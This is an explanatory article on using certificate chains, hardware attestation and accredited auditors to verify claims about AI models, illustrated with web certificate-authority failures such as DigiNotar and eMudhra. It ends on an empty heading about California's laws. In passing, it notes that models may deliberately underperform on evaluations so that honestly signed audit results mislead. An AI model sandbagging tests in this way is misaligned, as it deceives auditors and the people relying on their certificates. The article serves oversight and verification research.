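# Certification chains for AI systems and developers, and the hardware roots of trust beneath them

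## What a chain of trust is and what it could certify about AI

A chain of trust lets people accept a claim they cannot check themselves. Someone they already trust vouches for a second party, who vouches for a third, and so on until a party in the chain vouches for the claim. Web browsers use such chains to decide whether a site that uses a bank's name really belongs to that bank, and computers use a related kind to detect altered software as they start. Researchers have proposed applying both to artificial intelligence (AI), because the leading developers keep their models, training records and internal tests largely private, and outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word. The proposals combine digital certificates, outside auditors, and processors that can sign reports on the software they run.

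A chain of trust could certify a claim such as "this reply came from model H, which auditor A tested with result R." *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that produces this claim, along with a prototype. The software runs a benchmark on a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's operator. It then publishes the score in a transparency log, a public record where anyone can see additions and nobody can delete entries unnoticed. When a user later sends a prompt, the processor signs a statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. The trial used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and one result was that the model produced toxic text in 2.4% of test cases.

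A user who receives this statement must trust many parties. Auditor A must have picked a test that measures something relevant, and whoever recognised A as an auditor must have had good grounds. The processor's maker must have kept the signing key inside the chip, and the machine's operator must have found no way around the isolation. Somebody must have read the code inside the isolated region, because that code determines what "tested with result R" means. The user probably doesn't check signatures in person, and so must also trust the program that does. The user must trust the developer too, since it trained the model and could have trained it to do well on the test.

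### Hashes, signatures and certificates

H stands for a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256), and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated string. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are stored as a file, so their hash can serve as the model's name. This works because of two properties that Schnabl and colleagues require. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Without it, a developer could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, send the harmless one to the auditor and serve the other to customers. Pre-image resistance means nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the file, so a developer can publish H without giving away the weights.

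Any change to a model's weights changes its hash. Developers often serve a quantized copy of a model, with the weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory, and this copy has a different hash from the original even if it behaves much the same. Schnabl and colleagues link the two with an extra signed statement that the copy was made by quantizing the original. Experiments are still needed to tell whether a test of the copy is good evidence about the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their 4-bit copy scored 51.4% and a 16-bit version scored 58.9%, a gap they attribute to context size as well as precision.

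A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The check establishes who signed the message and that it is intact, but not that it is true. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) makes this point about signed logs of an AI agent's actions. The software that writes and signs the logs is also the software being checked, so if an operator has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the altered software will still write well-formed records and sign them properly.

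A public key is only a number, so a certificate is needed to establish whose it is. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson et al., 2008), the standard for certificates on the internet, defines a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject under the signature of a certificate authority. The certificate contains the names of the issuer and subject, the subject's key, a serial number and the dates between which it is valid. The standard allows the authority either to make the subject prove possession of the private key or to take the subject's word for it. For AI, certificates can carry more than names and keys. An accreditation body can sign a statement that A is a competent auditor, and A can sign a statement that the model with hash H obtained result R.

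The relying party is the person or organisation that acts on a certificate, such as a user, a hospital that buys an AI system, an insurer or a regulator. No relying party can hold the keys of every auditor and developer in advance, so it starts with a few. Cooper and colleagues give this as the reason that chains are necessary. The starting keys are called roots, or trust anchors, and the authorities between a root and the final certificate are called intermediates. Nobody vouches for a root. The relying party has chosen to trust it or, more often, has bought a device or installed a browser whose maker chose it. Cooper and colleagues call the choice "a matter of policy". The checking procedure is the same for every root, so an otherwise valid chain will pass even if its root doesn't deserve trust.

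### Checking a chain of three certificates

Suppose a hospital holds the public key of a national accreditation body, N. N has certified S, a supervisor of AI auditors. S has certified auditor A, and A has signed a statement that the model with hash H obtained result R on a named test. This hierarchy is imaginary, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar one, with an accreditation programme for auditors and a body above them that can withdraw accreditation. The hospital proceeds as follows.

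1. It checks the certificate that N issued to S, using N's public key, which it already has. If the signature holds, the hospital now has a key for S that it can believe.
2. With that key it checks the certificate that S issued to A, and so obtains a key for A.
3. With A's key it checks the statement about model H.

Cooper and colleagues set out the general conditions for a path of n certificates. The subject of certificate x must be the issuer of certificate x + 1, for every x from 1 to n − 1. The root must have issued certificate 1. Certificate n must be the one that the relying party wants to validate, and every certificate on the path must have been valid at the time in question. A root usually also has a certificate that it signs itself, but this does not count as a link, since it proves nothing that the hospital has not already assumed. The hospital's software must further confirm that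 S and A had authority to issue certificates, as opposed to merely holding one, and that no issuer has since withdrawn any of the three. (Strictly, an internet certificate ends in a name and a key. A statement about a model stretches the scheme, but the signatures work in the same way.)

The hospital does not have to trust whoever delivers the certificates. It can download all three from the developer's own website, because a forged or edited one would fail the signature check. A PDF with just an auditor's logo on it lacks this protection.

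But the hospital has learned only that A signed the result and that S, on N's authority, recognised A. It does not know whether A ran the test, whether S looked at A's work before certifying A, or whether the model now answering its queries has hash H. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the hospital cannot compute the hash to check.

### Two things called a chain of trust

The path from N to A is a chain of trust as Cooper (2005) uses the phrase in *Certification Path Building*, meaning a series of certificates between a trust anchor and the certificate in question. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued that document. Hardware engineers use the same phrase for the measured start-up of a machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a machine with three layers. Code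 in read-only memory measures the bootloader, by taking a hash of it, before starting it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting that, and the kernel could go on to measure an application. No layer may alter the record of its own measurement, so tampered software appears in a record that the layer beneath it has already made.

The two chains have little in common beyond their structure. Each link between N and A is one organisation's decision about another, perhaps made months ago, and it can fail through negligence, bribery or a stolen key. The links in a machine's start-up are computations, which can fail through bugs or physical tampering. A clean start-up record also doesn't mean that the software is good. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a TEE faithfully executes whatever code it receives.

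The chip's signing key connects them. The chip uses this key to sign its measurements, and the signed result is an attestation. Before a stranger can believe the attestation, someone, usually the manufacturer, has to confirm that the key is inside a genuine chip. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the manufacturer issues a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device's hardware. The manufacturer's key is then a root, and whoever accepts it accepts attestations from every chip the manufacturer has certified. A more cautious checker can instead store the keys of particular machines and trust only those. Birkholz and colleagues think this restriction is often important, because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible.

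Both chains appear in a procedure from *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which proposes a certificate for every reply that a model gives. An auditor or a court would check it in five steps:

1. Follow the certificates from the machine's Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip, to its manufacturer's root.
2. Check the chip's signature.
3. Compare the measurements with those of known-good system software.
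4. Compare the model's hash with the one that the model's vendor publishes.
5. Hash the reply and compare the outcome with the hash in the certificate.

Step 1 is delegation between organisations, and step 3 is a reading of the start-up record. Step 4 relies on the vendor's word again. It can establish that the model is the one the vendor published under that name, but to show that it is the model A tested, the reference hash would have to come from A. The machine must also have measured the model, and Sokolov warns that not all deployments do this. An attestation may cover only the boot configuration.

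### Audit and attestation

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They define hardware attestation as signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state. Competent auditors may differ in their conclusions, whereas checking a hardware attestation involves comparing values that either match or do not. Accountants also use "attestation" to mean a person's formal assurance, and Brundage and colleagues list "attestations about training processes" among the things a developer might give its auditor. Using the same word for both can cause confusion, because the reasons to believe a company's letter about its training are quite different from the reasons to believe a chip's signed hash.

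The word "audit" also has more than one meaning. Schnabl and colleagues use it for an agreed program that runs over an agreed dataset and returns a single result, so it can run inside a TEE. For Brundage and colleagues, an audit involves reviewing internal documents, interviewing staff in several departments and, in the most demanding cases, monitoring for years. A processor can attest to a benchmark score but not to an interview.

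### Five kinds of claim about AI

How far signatures can go depends on what one wants to certify.

| Claim | What signatures and hashes can settle | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the model | The holder of a given key signed this hash | Whether the key's owner deserves confidence |
| How the developer made it | The records match what the developer committed to earlier | Whether the records are complete and the methods sound |
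| What tests found | A signed result R for hash H, or certain test code produced R | Whether the test measures the danger |
| What is running now | A genuine chip measured hash H on this machine | Whether the unmeasured parts of the system matter |
| How the developer conducts itself | Nobody has edited a given record since someone signed it | Nearly everything else |

Publication is easy to certify, and software companies have signed their releases for decades. Claims about how a developer made a model are much harder to certify. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) observes that adversarial testing of a finished model can expose faults but cannot show whether a provider followed the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) procedure in its contract. The paper also considers running the whole process inside a TEE impractical for large models because of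 memory limits and overhead. In an older approach to outsourced computation, the worker commits to a record of the job and the customer checks a sample of it, which gives the customer a chance of catching cheating but no guarantee.

Test results suit certificates up to a point, but a genuine signature can be attached to a misleading result. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. If one of these passes a test for dangerous abilities, the auditor has signed honestly and the hash matches, but R is a poor guide to what the model can do.

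Without special hardware, a user who wants to check which model is running sees only its text, so any test has to be statistical. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the substitutes that a provider might serve under the advertised model's name: a smaller model of the same family (such as 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion), a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a complete substitution in 78% of trials, and flagged only 8% of trials in which the provider had slightly changed the sampling temperature, a setting for how random the replies are. But it also flagged 61% of trials in which the same model had only moved between minimum and high reasoning effort. A customer could use such a test as grounds for asking questions, but hardly as proof of fraud. A hardware attestation,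 where it holds, replaces these percentages with a comparison of hashes.

The developer's conduct is at the far end. Brundage and colleagues argue that the company as a whole is the most important thing to audit, partly because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A true finding about the flagship model can so give a misleading picture of the company. Signatures can protect meeting notes from later editing, but an auditor learns by asking people whether the safety team can stop a release in practice.

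### Who might defeat the chain

A safeguard that stops one kind of failure may do nothing about another. In the mildest case, a careless developer deploys the wrong version of a model, attaches last year's audit to this year's release, or relaxes a filter after the audit. Comparing hashes easily catches the first two mistakes, and Schnabl and colleagues list protection against such mix-ups as one benefit of their design.

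A dishonest developer may show the auditor a cleaned-up model or hide whole systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit supports. They expect audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to detect mistakes and negligence but generally not deliberate fraud, which AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to detect. In January 2026 they considered neither of the upper levels feasible yet. The audits then available therefore could not be relied on to catch a developer that deliberately deceives, which is the kind most sceptics of AI companies have in mind.

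The dishonest machine operator controls the building and the computers in it. Schnabl and colleagues assume that such an operator can copy memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state and look for side channels, which are traces, such as timing, that reveal secrets. The operator may be a cloud company, a reseller that saves money by serving a cheaper model, or the developer itself.

A signature check cannot detect a captured auditor whose key is genuine and whose accreditation is valid, so the remedies are institutional. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and developer. At AAL-3, they also require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

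A state can put pressure on several links at once. It might order a chip maker to certify a false key and an accreditation body to recognise an auditor that will do what the state wants, and every signature would still verify. States may also be the parties under inspection. Brundage and colleagues suggest that checking an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety may require AAL-4, with several independently chosen audit teams and destructive tests on samples of chips to look for tampering. They say even an AAL-3 audit could not detect a compromised hardware supply chain.

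### Whether trust disappears or moves

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that can inform the choice. A chain supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but someone must still decide whether to trust the system. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because one must now rely on the hardware vendor's endorsements and the independence of whoever appraises the evidence.

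The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues runs on Amazon's cloud and uses Amazon's own isolation technology. Because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the machine operator, the prototype does little for a user who worries about Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on several vendors' technology, so that every party can later pick the attestation it trusts. This weakens confidentiality, because each additional platform holds the weights and the private test data, and one broken platform is enough to leak them.

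Moving trust can still be worthwhile. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is serving something other than the audited model. With an attestation, the user relies instead on the chip maker, whoever checks the attestation and the source of the reference hash. Suppose these fail independently, with probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5%. All three hold with probability 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, so the chance that a substitution could go undetected is at most about 10%, half the original figure. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, each added link can also fail, so adding one helps only if it replaces something less reliable. The calculation also assumes that the links fail independently. If the developer supplies the reference hash, the risk returns to the original 20%, and if one government can instruct all three parties, the user is relying on that government.

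## Choosing the roots and limiting what each may certify

Certificate chains between strangers have been tested longest on the web, where companies that hold root keys have sold certificates to websites since the 1990s. A browser accepts a site's certificate if it leads back to any root on the browser maker's list. Attackers have rarely broken the signatures and have had more success breaking into the companies that sign. Some of those companies have also made serious mistakes without being attacked. Whoever chooses the roots for AI certificates has to plan for both break-ins and mistakes.

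### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that grew out of a partnership of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, Dutch government services, and electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. The Dutch telecommunications regulator had registered it, the government had accredited it, and PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited it against the European standard for issuers of such signatures. Its signing servers were in a secured room, on a part of the network with no direct connection to the internet.

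Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the DigiNotar intrusion in *Black Tulip*. They worked for Fox-IT, a security company that DigiNotar called in and the Dutch government later directed. On June 17, 2011, an intruder took over DigiNotar's public web servers, then moved through the office network and reached the signing servers on July 1 by tunnelling through machines the intruder already controlled. The network had 24 segments, but the firewall between them contained many exceptions, and the intruder compromised all eight signing servers.

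DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that holds keys and signs on request without releasing them. Staff switched a key on with a smartcard, and DigiNotar had almost no records of when anyone had done so. Some servers were signing routine lists automatically, so their keys must have been on, and an intruder who controlled such a server could have the module sign anything without stealing a key. Any scheme that relies on a chip to protect a key is open to the same attack, because whoever controls the requests may not need the key.

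The first false certificate dates from July 10. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not give a final count, because the servers stored their own logs, which the intruder had tampered with. They also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's records, including some on the server for government certificates.

DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on July 19, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. They revoked the ones they knew of, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities. DigiNotar had missed a certificate valid for every address under google.com, which someone used to impersonate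 Google to people in Iran. The impersonator could probably read their mail and collect their passwords. Browsers that received the certificate checked with DigiNotar whether it was still valid, and these checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. That is only a rough count of victims, since many people can share an address and some older browsers did not make the check.

A Gmail user in Iran ended the attack on August 28 by posting a warning from his browser, Chrome, on a Google help forum. In addition to the normal certificate checks, Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites should use. This caught the attack because the attacker had picked a site owned by Google, which also makes Chrome, whereas a bank's customers would have seen nothing unusual.

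DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, seven weeks after the first false certificate was issued. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust on September 3, and most browser makers that had not already acted did the same. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20. The Dutch tax administration still depended on some DigiNotar certificates, so it kept them in service, with extra precautions, after the general revocation on November 1.

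### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was a much larger authority, with roughly 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. That September, Google found certificates for google.com in public certificate logs. Symantec's Thawte brand had created them during internal tests, without Google's permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. After Google found more, Symantec's count rose to 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

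In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found another batch in the same logs. Symantec had let outside partners check applicants and had supervised them poorly. It admitted to 127 affected certificates, counting only those it knew to be wrong. Google's engineers put the number at 30,000 or more, because they counted every certificate that relied on checks they could no longer trust. An AI certification scheme would face the same dispute if it discovered that an auditor had cut corners, since most of that auditor's conclusions might still be right.

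Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, 21 months after Ayer's report and three years after the google.com certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

Entrust lost its place in 2024 over smaller faults. Its certificates generally named the right organisations but broke rules about content and format. In the largest batch, more than 26,000 lacked a required link to the issuer's policy, and Entrust at first resisted revoking them. Contributors to Mozilla's public bug tracker examined the errors, and in May Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published a list of them. Google announced in June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates but would accept existing ones until they expired. The cut-off fell in November. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust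 CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, called the decision firm but left open a return if Entrust showed real change.

No one had shown that an attacker exploited Entrust's errors. Google was judging how the company behaved after being caught, because an authority that mishandles harmless faults can be expected to mishandle a dangerous one. That is reasonable, but such a decision requires human judgement and can't be made by checking signatures.

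### eMudhra, 2026

On October 17, 2026, a researcher who goes by Wayne reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Each private key is a number *d*, and its public key is *d* × *G*, the result of adding *d* copies of *G*, a fixed point on an elliptic curve, under the curve's own arithmetic. Computing the public key from *d* is easy, but recovering *d* from the public key is infeasible if *d* is a random 384-bit number, which allows about 10^115 values. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight private keys from the public certificates. All were below 256, and one was 4. The public keys looked valid, so checks on the certificates' structure found nothing wrong.

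The cause was a home-made script, according to the company's account in *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026). On April 30, 2025, eMudhra staff generated sound keys inside a hardware module and then rehearsed moving them to another site. When the keys returned, the script misread them and created truncated copies with almost the same labels. Staff sent the copies for certification. Nobody compared the certified keys with the originals or tested their strength. eMudhra says it was working to a deadline, partly because browser makers were about to tighten their rules.

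The response was much faster than in 2011. Jackson records in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and Firefox was blocking the certificates by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). But the keys had been publicly accessible for more than 17 months. The main browsers require certificates to appear in public logs, and none made with the six website keys did, so those browsers were probably safe throughout. Helme warns that most other software, including common download tools and build systems, does not consult the logs or check for revocation by default.

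eMudhra had passed two audits in that time. NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* quotes Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, who pointed to an earlier warning: in May 2025, eMudhra's revocation lists had carried invalid signatures, and the company signed them again with the same weak keys. In November it revoked eight more intermediates, which it had called unaffected in October, because it could not show that it had handled their keys properly. By then it had decided to leave the global website business, which Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why* puts at about 1% of its revenue.

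### Why good signatures gave poor protection

DigiNotar had no business relationship with Google that would justify certifying google.com, but browsers accepted the certificate anyway. Unless someone had restricted it, each root could certify any name on the web. Buying from the most careful authority therefore didn't protect a company from the least careful one, because an attacker could use any trusted authority. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, an internet address where Cloudflare runs a public service. Cloudflare has no evidence that anyone misused them. Fina had only about 201 certificates in force, by the count of the industry blog Unmitigated Risk, but Windows trusted it for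 the whole web.

The open list also weakened demand for careful authorities. A website pays for its certificate, while the visitors who rely on it pay nothing and usually don't know which authority issued it. The website wants a certificate that works in every browser, at a low price and without delay. A strict authority adds cost and paperwork, and its customers are still exposed to other authorities' mistakes. Developers who pay for their own AI audits put similar pressure on auditors, which accreditation has to counter.

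Audits might have made up for this, but auditors mostly checked whether an authority had written procedures and sample records showing that staff followed them. The clearest evidence of how much this can miss is eMudhra's case, where two audit cycles failed to find keys that a laptop could recover from public files in under a second. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports eMudhra's defence that the industry's baseline rules did not require a check of key strength. If so, the standard left out the test needed to find the weak keys, and the auditors may have done everything it required. An AI audit standard could easily have a similar gap. For example, it might require auditors to check that a developer has a procedure for matching deployed weights to tested weights, but not to compare the hashes themselves.

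Large certificate authorities were harder to remove, even after the worst failures. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because few sites outside the Netherlands used it. Dropping Symantec that quickly would have caused error pages across the web, and users might have blamed the browser. The comparison is imperfect because DigiNotar's certificates were part of a live attack and nobody had shown an attack with Symantec's. Dropping a small authority still harms its customers. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing. The incident record on Mozilla's Bugzilla, *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints from users who could not load two Indian government sites.

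Browser makers have since found a less disruptive method. They reject only certificates that an authority issues after a set date, which gives its existing customers time to switch to another authority. This helps little after a break-in at the authority, because the attacker may be able to backdate certificates.

### How browser makers became the supervisors

DigiNotar's false certificates still had valid signatures even after they were discovered. Browser makers changed the list of roots their software accepted, which they could do within hours on hundreds of millions of machines. Their users were at risk, and certificate sales were not their main income. An authority that Chrome rejects also has very little to sell, since most visitors to a site with its certificate see a warning.

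This power let browser makers set terms. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) states that a root's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. This test puts the burden on the authority to keep justifying its place. Google applied it that year to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Ryan Hurst, a veteran of the certificate industry, described the decision in Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* as another case of authorities failing to learn from their incidents.

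The CA/Browser Forum, whose members include both certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the detailed rules. But in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), the Czech academic network CESNET described the forum to its users as primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. CESNET was notifying them that they had to renew their certificates, because the Greek authority HARICA had broken its own issuing policy and the forum's rules gave HARICA five days to revoke the certificates.

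Outsiders did much of the detecting. Ayer, Wayne and a Gmail user had no official role, and each worked from public evidence. Browser makers provided a place to report problems and had the power to act on them. Authorities must also publish accounts of their own failures, many of which are undramatic. In one tally by Mozilla (2026), 14 of 75 incidents were failures to disclose something and 9 were breaches of policy.

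The arrangement has weaknesses. Apple blocked eMudhra's certificates in Safari in October 2026, but iTnews found that command-line tools on Macs kept accepting them until a later system update. Browser makers also disagree about which authorities to trust. Microsoft's products accepted Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari had never trusted Fina. Google and Microsoft run certificate authorities themselves, so they judge their own competitors. Governments may also want to overrule browser makers. Unmitigated Risk notes that Fina was on the European Union's official list of authorities and warns that newer EU rules could force every browser to accept the authorities on it.

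Browser makers decide which roots to trust for web certificates, but nobody yet has that role for AI certificates. The nearest candidates are organisations that already stand between developers and users and can easily refuse a model, such as cloud platforms, government purchasing departments and insurers. None is in quite the same position as a browser maker. A cloud platform may have invested in the developer whose certificate it would have to reject, and a hospital that has built its records system around one model can't drop it in three hours. If nobody with a browser maker's power maintains the list of trusted roots, a bad root will probably stay on it.

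### The arithmetic of many roots

The rule for combining roots matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a relying party accepts any of 100 interchangeable roots, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of misissuing a certificate. The chance that none does so in a year is 0.999^100 ≈ 0.905, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. If one carelessly run root has a 5% chance instead, the total rises to about 14%. Removing that root would reduce the total more than halving the risk at 40 of the careful ones.

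Now suppose that two particular roots must both sign. The chance that both fail in a year is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The price is that either root can block an honest applicant, through error, overwork or spite. Suppose each wrongly turns away 1% of honest applicants, again independently:

| Signatures required | Yearly chance that enough roots misissue | Chance that an honest applicant is blocked |
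|---|---|---|
| One root only | 0.1% | 1% |
| Any one of 100 | 9.5% | Practically nil |
| Two named roots, both | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| Any two of 100 | 0.46% | Practically nil |

The figures for several signatures are upper limits, because two roots that fail in the same year have probably not certified the same falsehood. Requiring signatures from any two of three roots seems to be the best trade-off. It is only slightly less secure than requiring them from two named roots, and no single root has a veto. Accepting any two of 100 is much less secure, because an attacker can choose among 4,950 pairs.

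These figures are most likely to mislead because they assume that the roots fail independently. Suppose there is also a chance of one in 10,000 per year that a single event fools both named roots. The joint risk is then about 101 in a million, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Such events do occur. Sectigo, another authority, signed certificates for eMudhra's eight weak keys in May 2025, so two organisations vouched for keys that neither had tested. (Browsers needed only one of the two signatures, so Sectigo's gave attackers a second route without giving users an extra check.) Fadilpašić reported in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* (October 2026) that hackers had obtained false certificates after hijacking three country-code domains, the level of the naming system that includes .nl and .in. Several honest authorities can all wrongly confirm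 an applicant if they consult the same hijacked records.

In AI certification, two auditors who sign after reading the same test report from the developer provide little more assurance than one. Requiring two signatures is worthwhile if each signer has obtained its own evidence, preferably with different tools and from different people.

### Roots for an AI scheme

Judging by the web's experience, AI certification should use a small number of roots, each limited to one kind of claim, and require two or more signatures where a false certificate would do the most harm. The web needed many authorities partly because millions of sites wanted certificates quickly and cheaply. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and their audits take weeks or months, so a slower and narrower system would inconvenience far fewer people.

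A single root is the simplest arrangement. Everyone knows who is responsible, and inspectors can concentrate on one organisation. But a single root is almost impossible to remove, because every certificate in use depends on it. Even a planned replacement is slow. The internet's naming system has a single root key for its signed records, and its managers postponed the first replacement from October 2017 to October 2018 after finding that many machines might not be ready for the new key. A single AI root would also belong to some country, and other countries would have good reason not to accept it.

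A scheme with several interchangeable roots can dismiss one and continue, and each government can have its own. But the scheme is then only as trustworthy as its weakest root. The roots also compete for customers, and a developer turned down by a strict one could apply to a lenient one.

Requiring several signatures suits claims that rivals must agree on. If American and Chinese bodies must both sign a statement about a model, neither side needs to trust the other's root. But either side could hold up a rival's product by declining to sign. A third signer that both accept would remove this veto, if one can be found. For everyday claims, such as who published a model, the extra delay is hard to justify.

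#### Limits on names, claims, time and delegation

Limiting what each root may certify gets less attention than choosing the roots, and may be more worthwhile. Suppose each of the 100 roots in the earlier example could certify only its own hundredth of all names. The chance of misissuance somewhere on the web would still be 9.5% a year, but the owner of any one name would face a risk of 0.1%, from a single known authority. The internet certificate standard already has a field for such limits, and browser makers can also impose them in their own software. A limit to French domains seems an obvious one for a root of the French government's cybersecurity agency, but Google imposed it in Chrome only after certificates for Google's domains appeared beneath that root in 2013.

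Limits of this kind suit AI certificates because the claims they certify differ so much. A chip maker's root could certify only that a key belongs to a genuine chip. An accreditation body's root could certify only auditors in its own jurisdiction. An auditor licensed for cybersecurity tests could not sign a result on biological weapons, and a developer's key could name only that developer's models. Someone who stole the chip maker's key could still certify fake chips, but not fake audits. These limits work only if the relying party insists on software that rejects any certificate outside its issuer's limits.

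Browser makers have been moving in this direction. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* describes a rule that roots in Chrome's list may be used only for website certificates, with a deadline of June 2026. DigiCert reports that Google will allow each authority at most two active website roots from September 2027. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, which limits the damage if someone steals the key unnoticed. For AI, 15 years would be far too long because the models and the tests for them change so quickly.

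The power to delegate also needs a limit, as Symantec's partners showed. Google now requires approval before a certificate authority extends its trust to an outside company. The Japanese authority SECOM admitted in a 2026 report on Mozilla's Bugzilla, *SECOM*, that it had certified two intermediates run by another firm without this approval. The equivalent in an AI scheme would be an accredited auditor handing its testing to a subcontractor nobody has examined.

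A scheme also has to choose its first roots. Google (2026) is planning a new list of roots designed to withstand quantum computers. It intends to start with organisations that already run public certificate logs for Chrome, because they have a record of keeping such services reliable. An AI scheme could similarly start with bodies that have published competent evaluations for some years. This would reward demonstrated ability, but it would also favour incumbents and bodies that developers already know.

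#### Doing without central roots

Two older proposals would leave the choice of roots to users. One is the web of trust, which Phil Zimmermann designed for his email encryption program PGP in the early 1990s. It has no authorities, so no company or government can corrupt the whole system by taking over a single organization. People sign one another's keys after checking identities, and each user decides whose signatures to trust. GnuPG, a widely used successor to PGP, by default accepts a key signed by one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people.

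The web of trust never spread far beyond specialists, because users have to judge how carefully strangers have checked other strangers. Its openness also invites abuse. In 2019 someone attached tens of thousands of junk signatures to two well-known developers' keys on the public servers, which made the keys unusable in some software. Laboratories and universities could build a similar web by signing one another's keys, and a hospital might accept an auditor whom three of them recognised. But AI evaluation is a small field whose members often share funders and former employers, so three signatures may be weaker evidence than they appear. A PGP signature also certifies only who owns a key, whereas these signatures would have to certify an auditor's competence, which is harder to establish and which friendly colleagues judge poorly.

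Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher, presented the other proposal in August 2011, a few weeks before DigiNotar's collapse. His browser extension, Convergence, replaced authorities with notaries, which are servers in different parts of the internet. When a browser received a site's certificate, it asked several notaries which certificate they saw at the same address. If an attacker had intercepted only this user's connection, the notaries would see a different certificate and the browser would warn the user. Users chose their own notaries and could require a majority or all of them to agree. To protect privacy, the browser passed each request through one notary to another, so that neither could tell which user was visiting which site. Marlinspike mainly wanted users to be able to drop a notary at any time without losing access to much of the web, which they could not do with Symantec.

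Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security at Google, gave the best-known reply a month later. He argued that hardly any users would change the default settings, so the browser maker would in effect choose the notaries and would have to keep them running for everyone. Large sites that use several certificates at once would set off false alarms. Notaries also cannot detect an attacker close to the website's own server, because they all receive the same false certificate.

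Notaries could still help expose a developer that gave the auditor a special version of its model. Several independent organisations could buy access under ordinary customer accounts, run the same tests, and compare their results with the auditor's. This would work only if the developer could not recognise the testers. Because notaries can observe the model only from outside, their comparison would not reveal false training records or a misleading model given to every customer.

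## Licensing and supervising the auditors

In the hospital's hypothetical certification chain, a supervisor S vouched for auditor A. A real scheme also needs a supervisor to decide who may audit AI developers, check the auditors' work and dismiss bad auditors. American states began to create such supervisors in 2026, but none has a complete system yet. California will soon recognise auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year but has no one to decide who is qualified.

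### California's two laws

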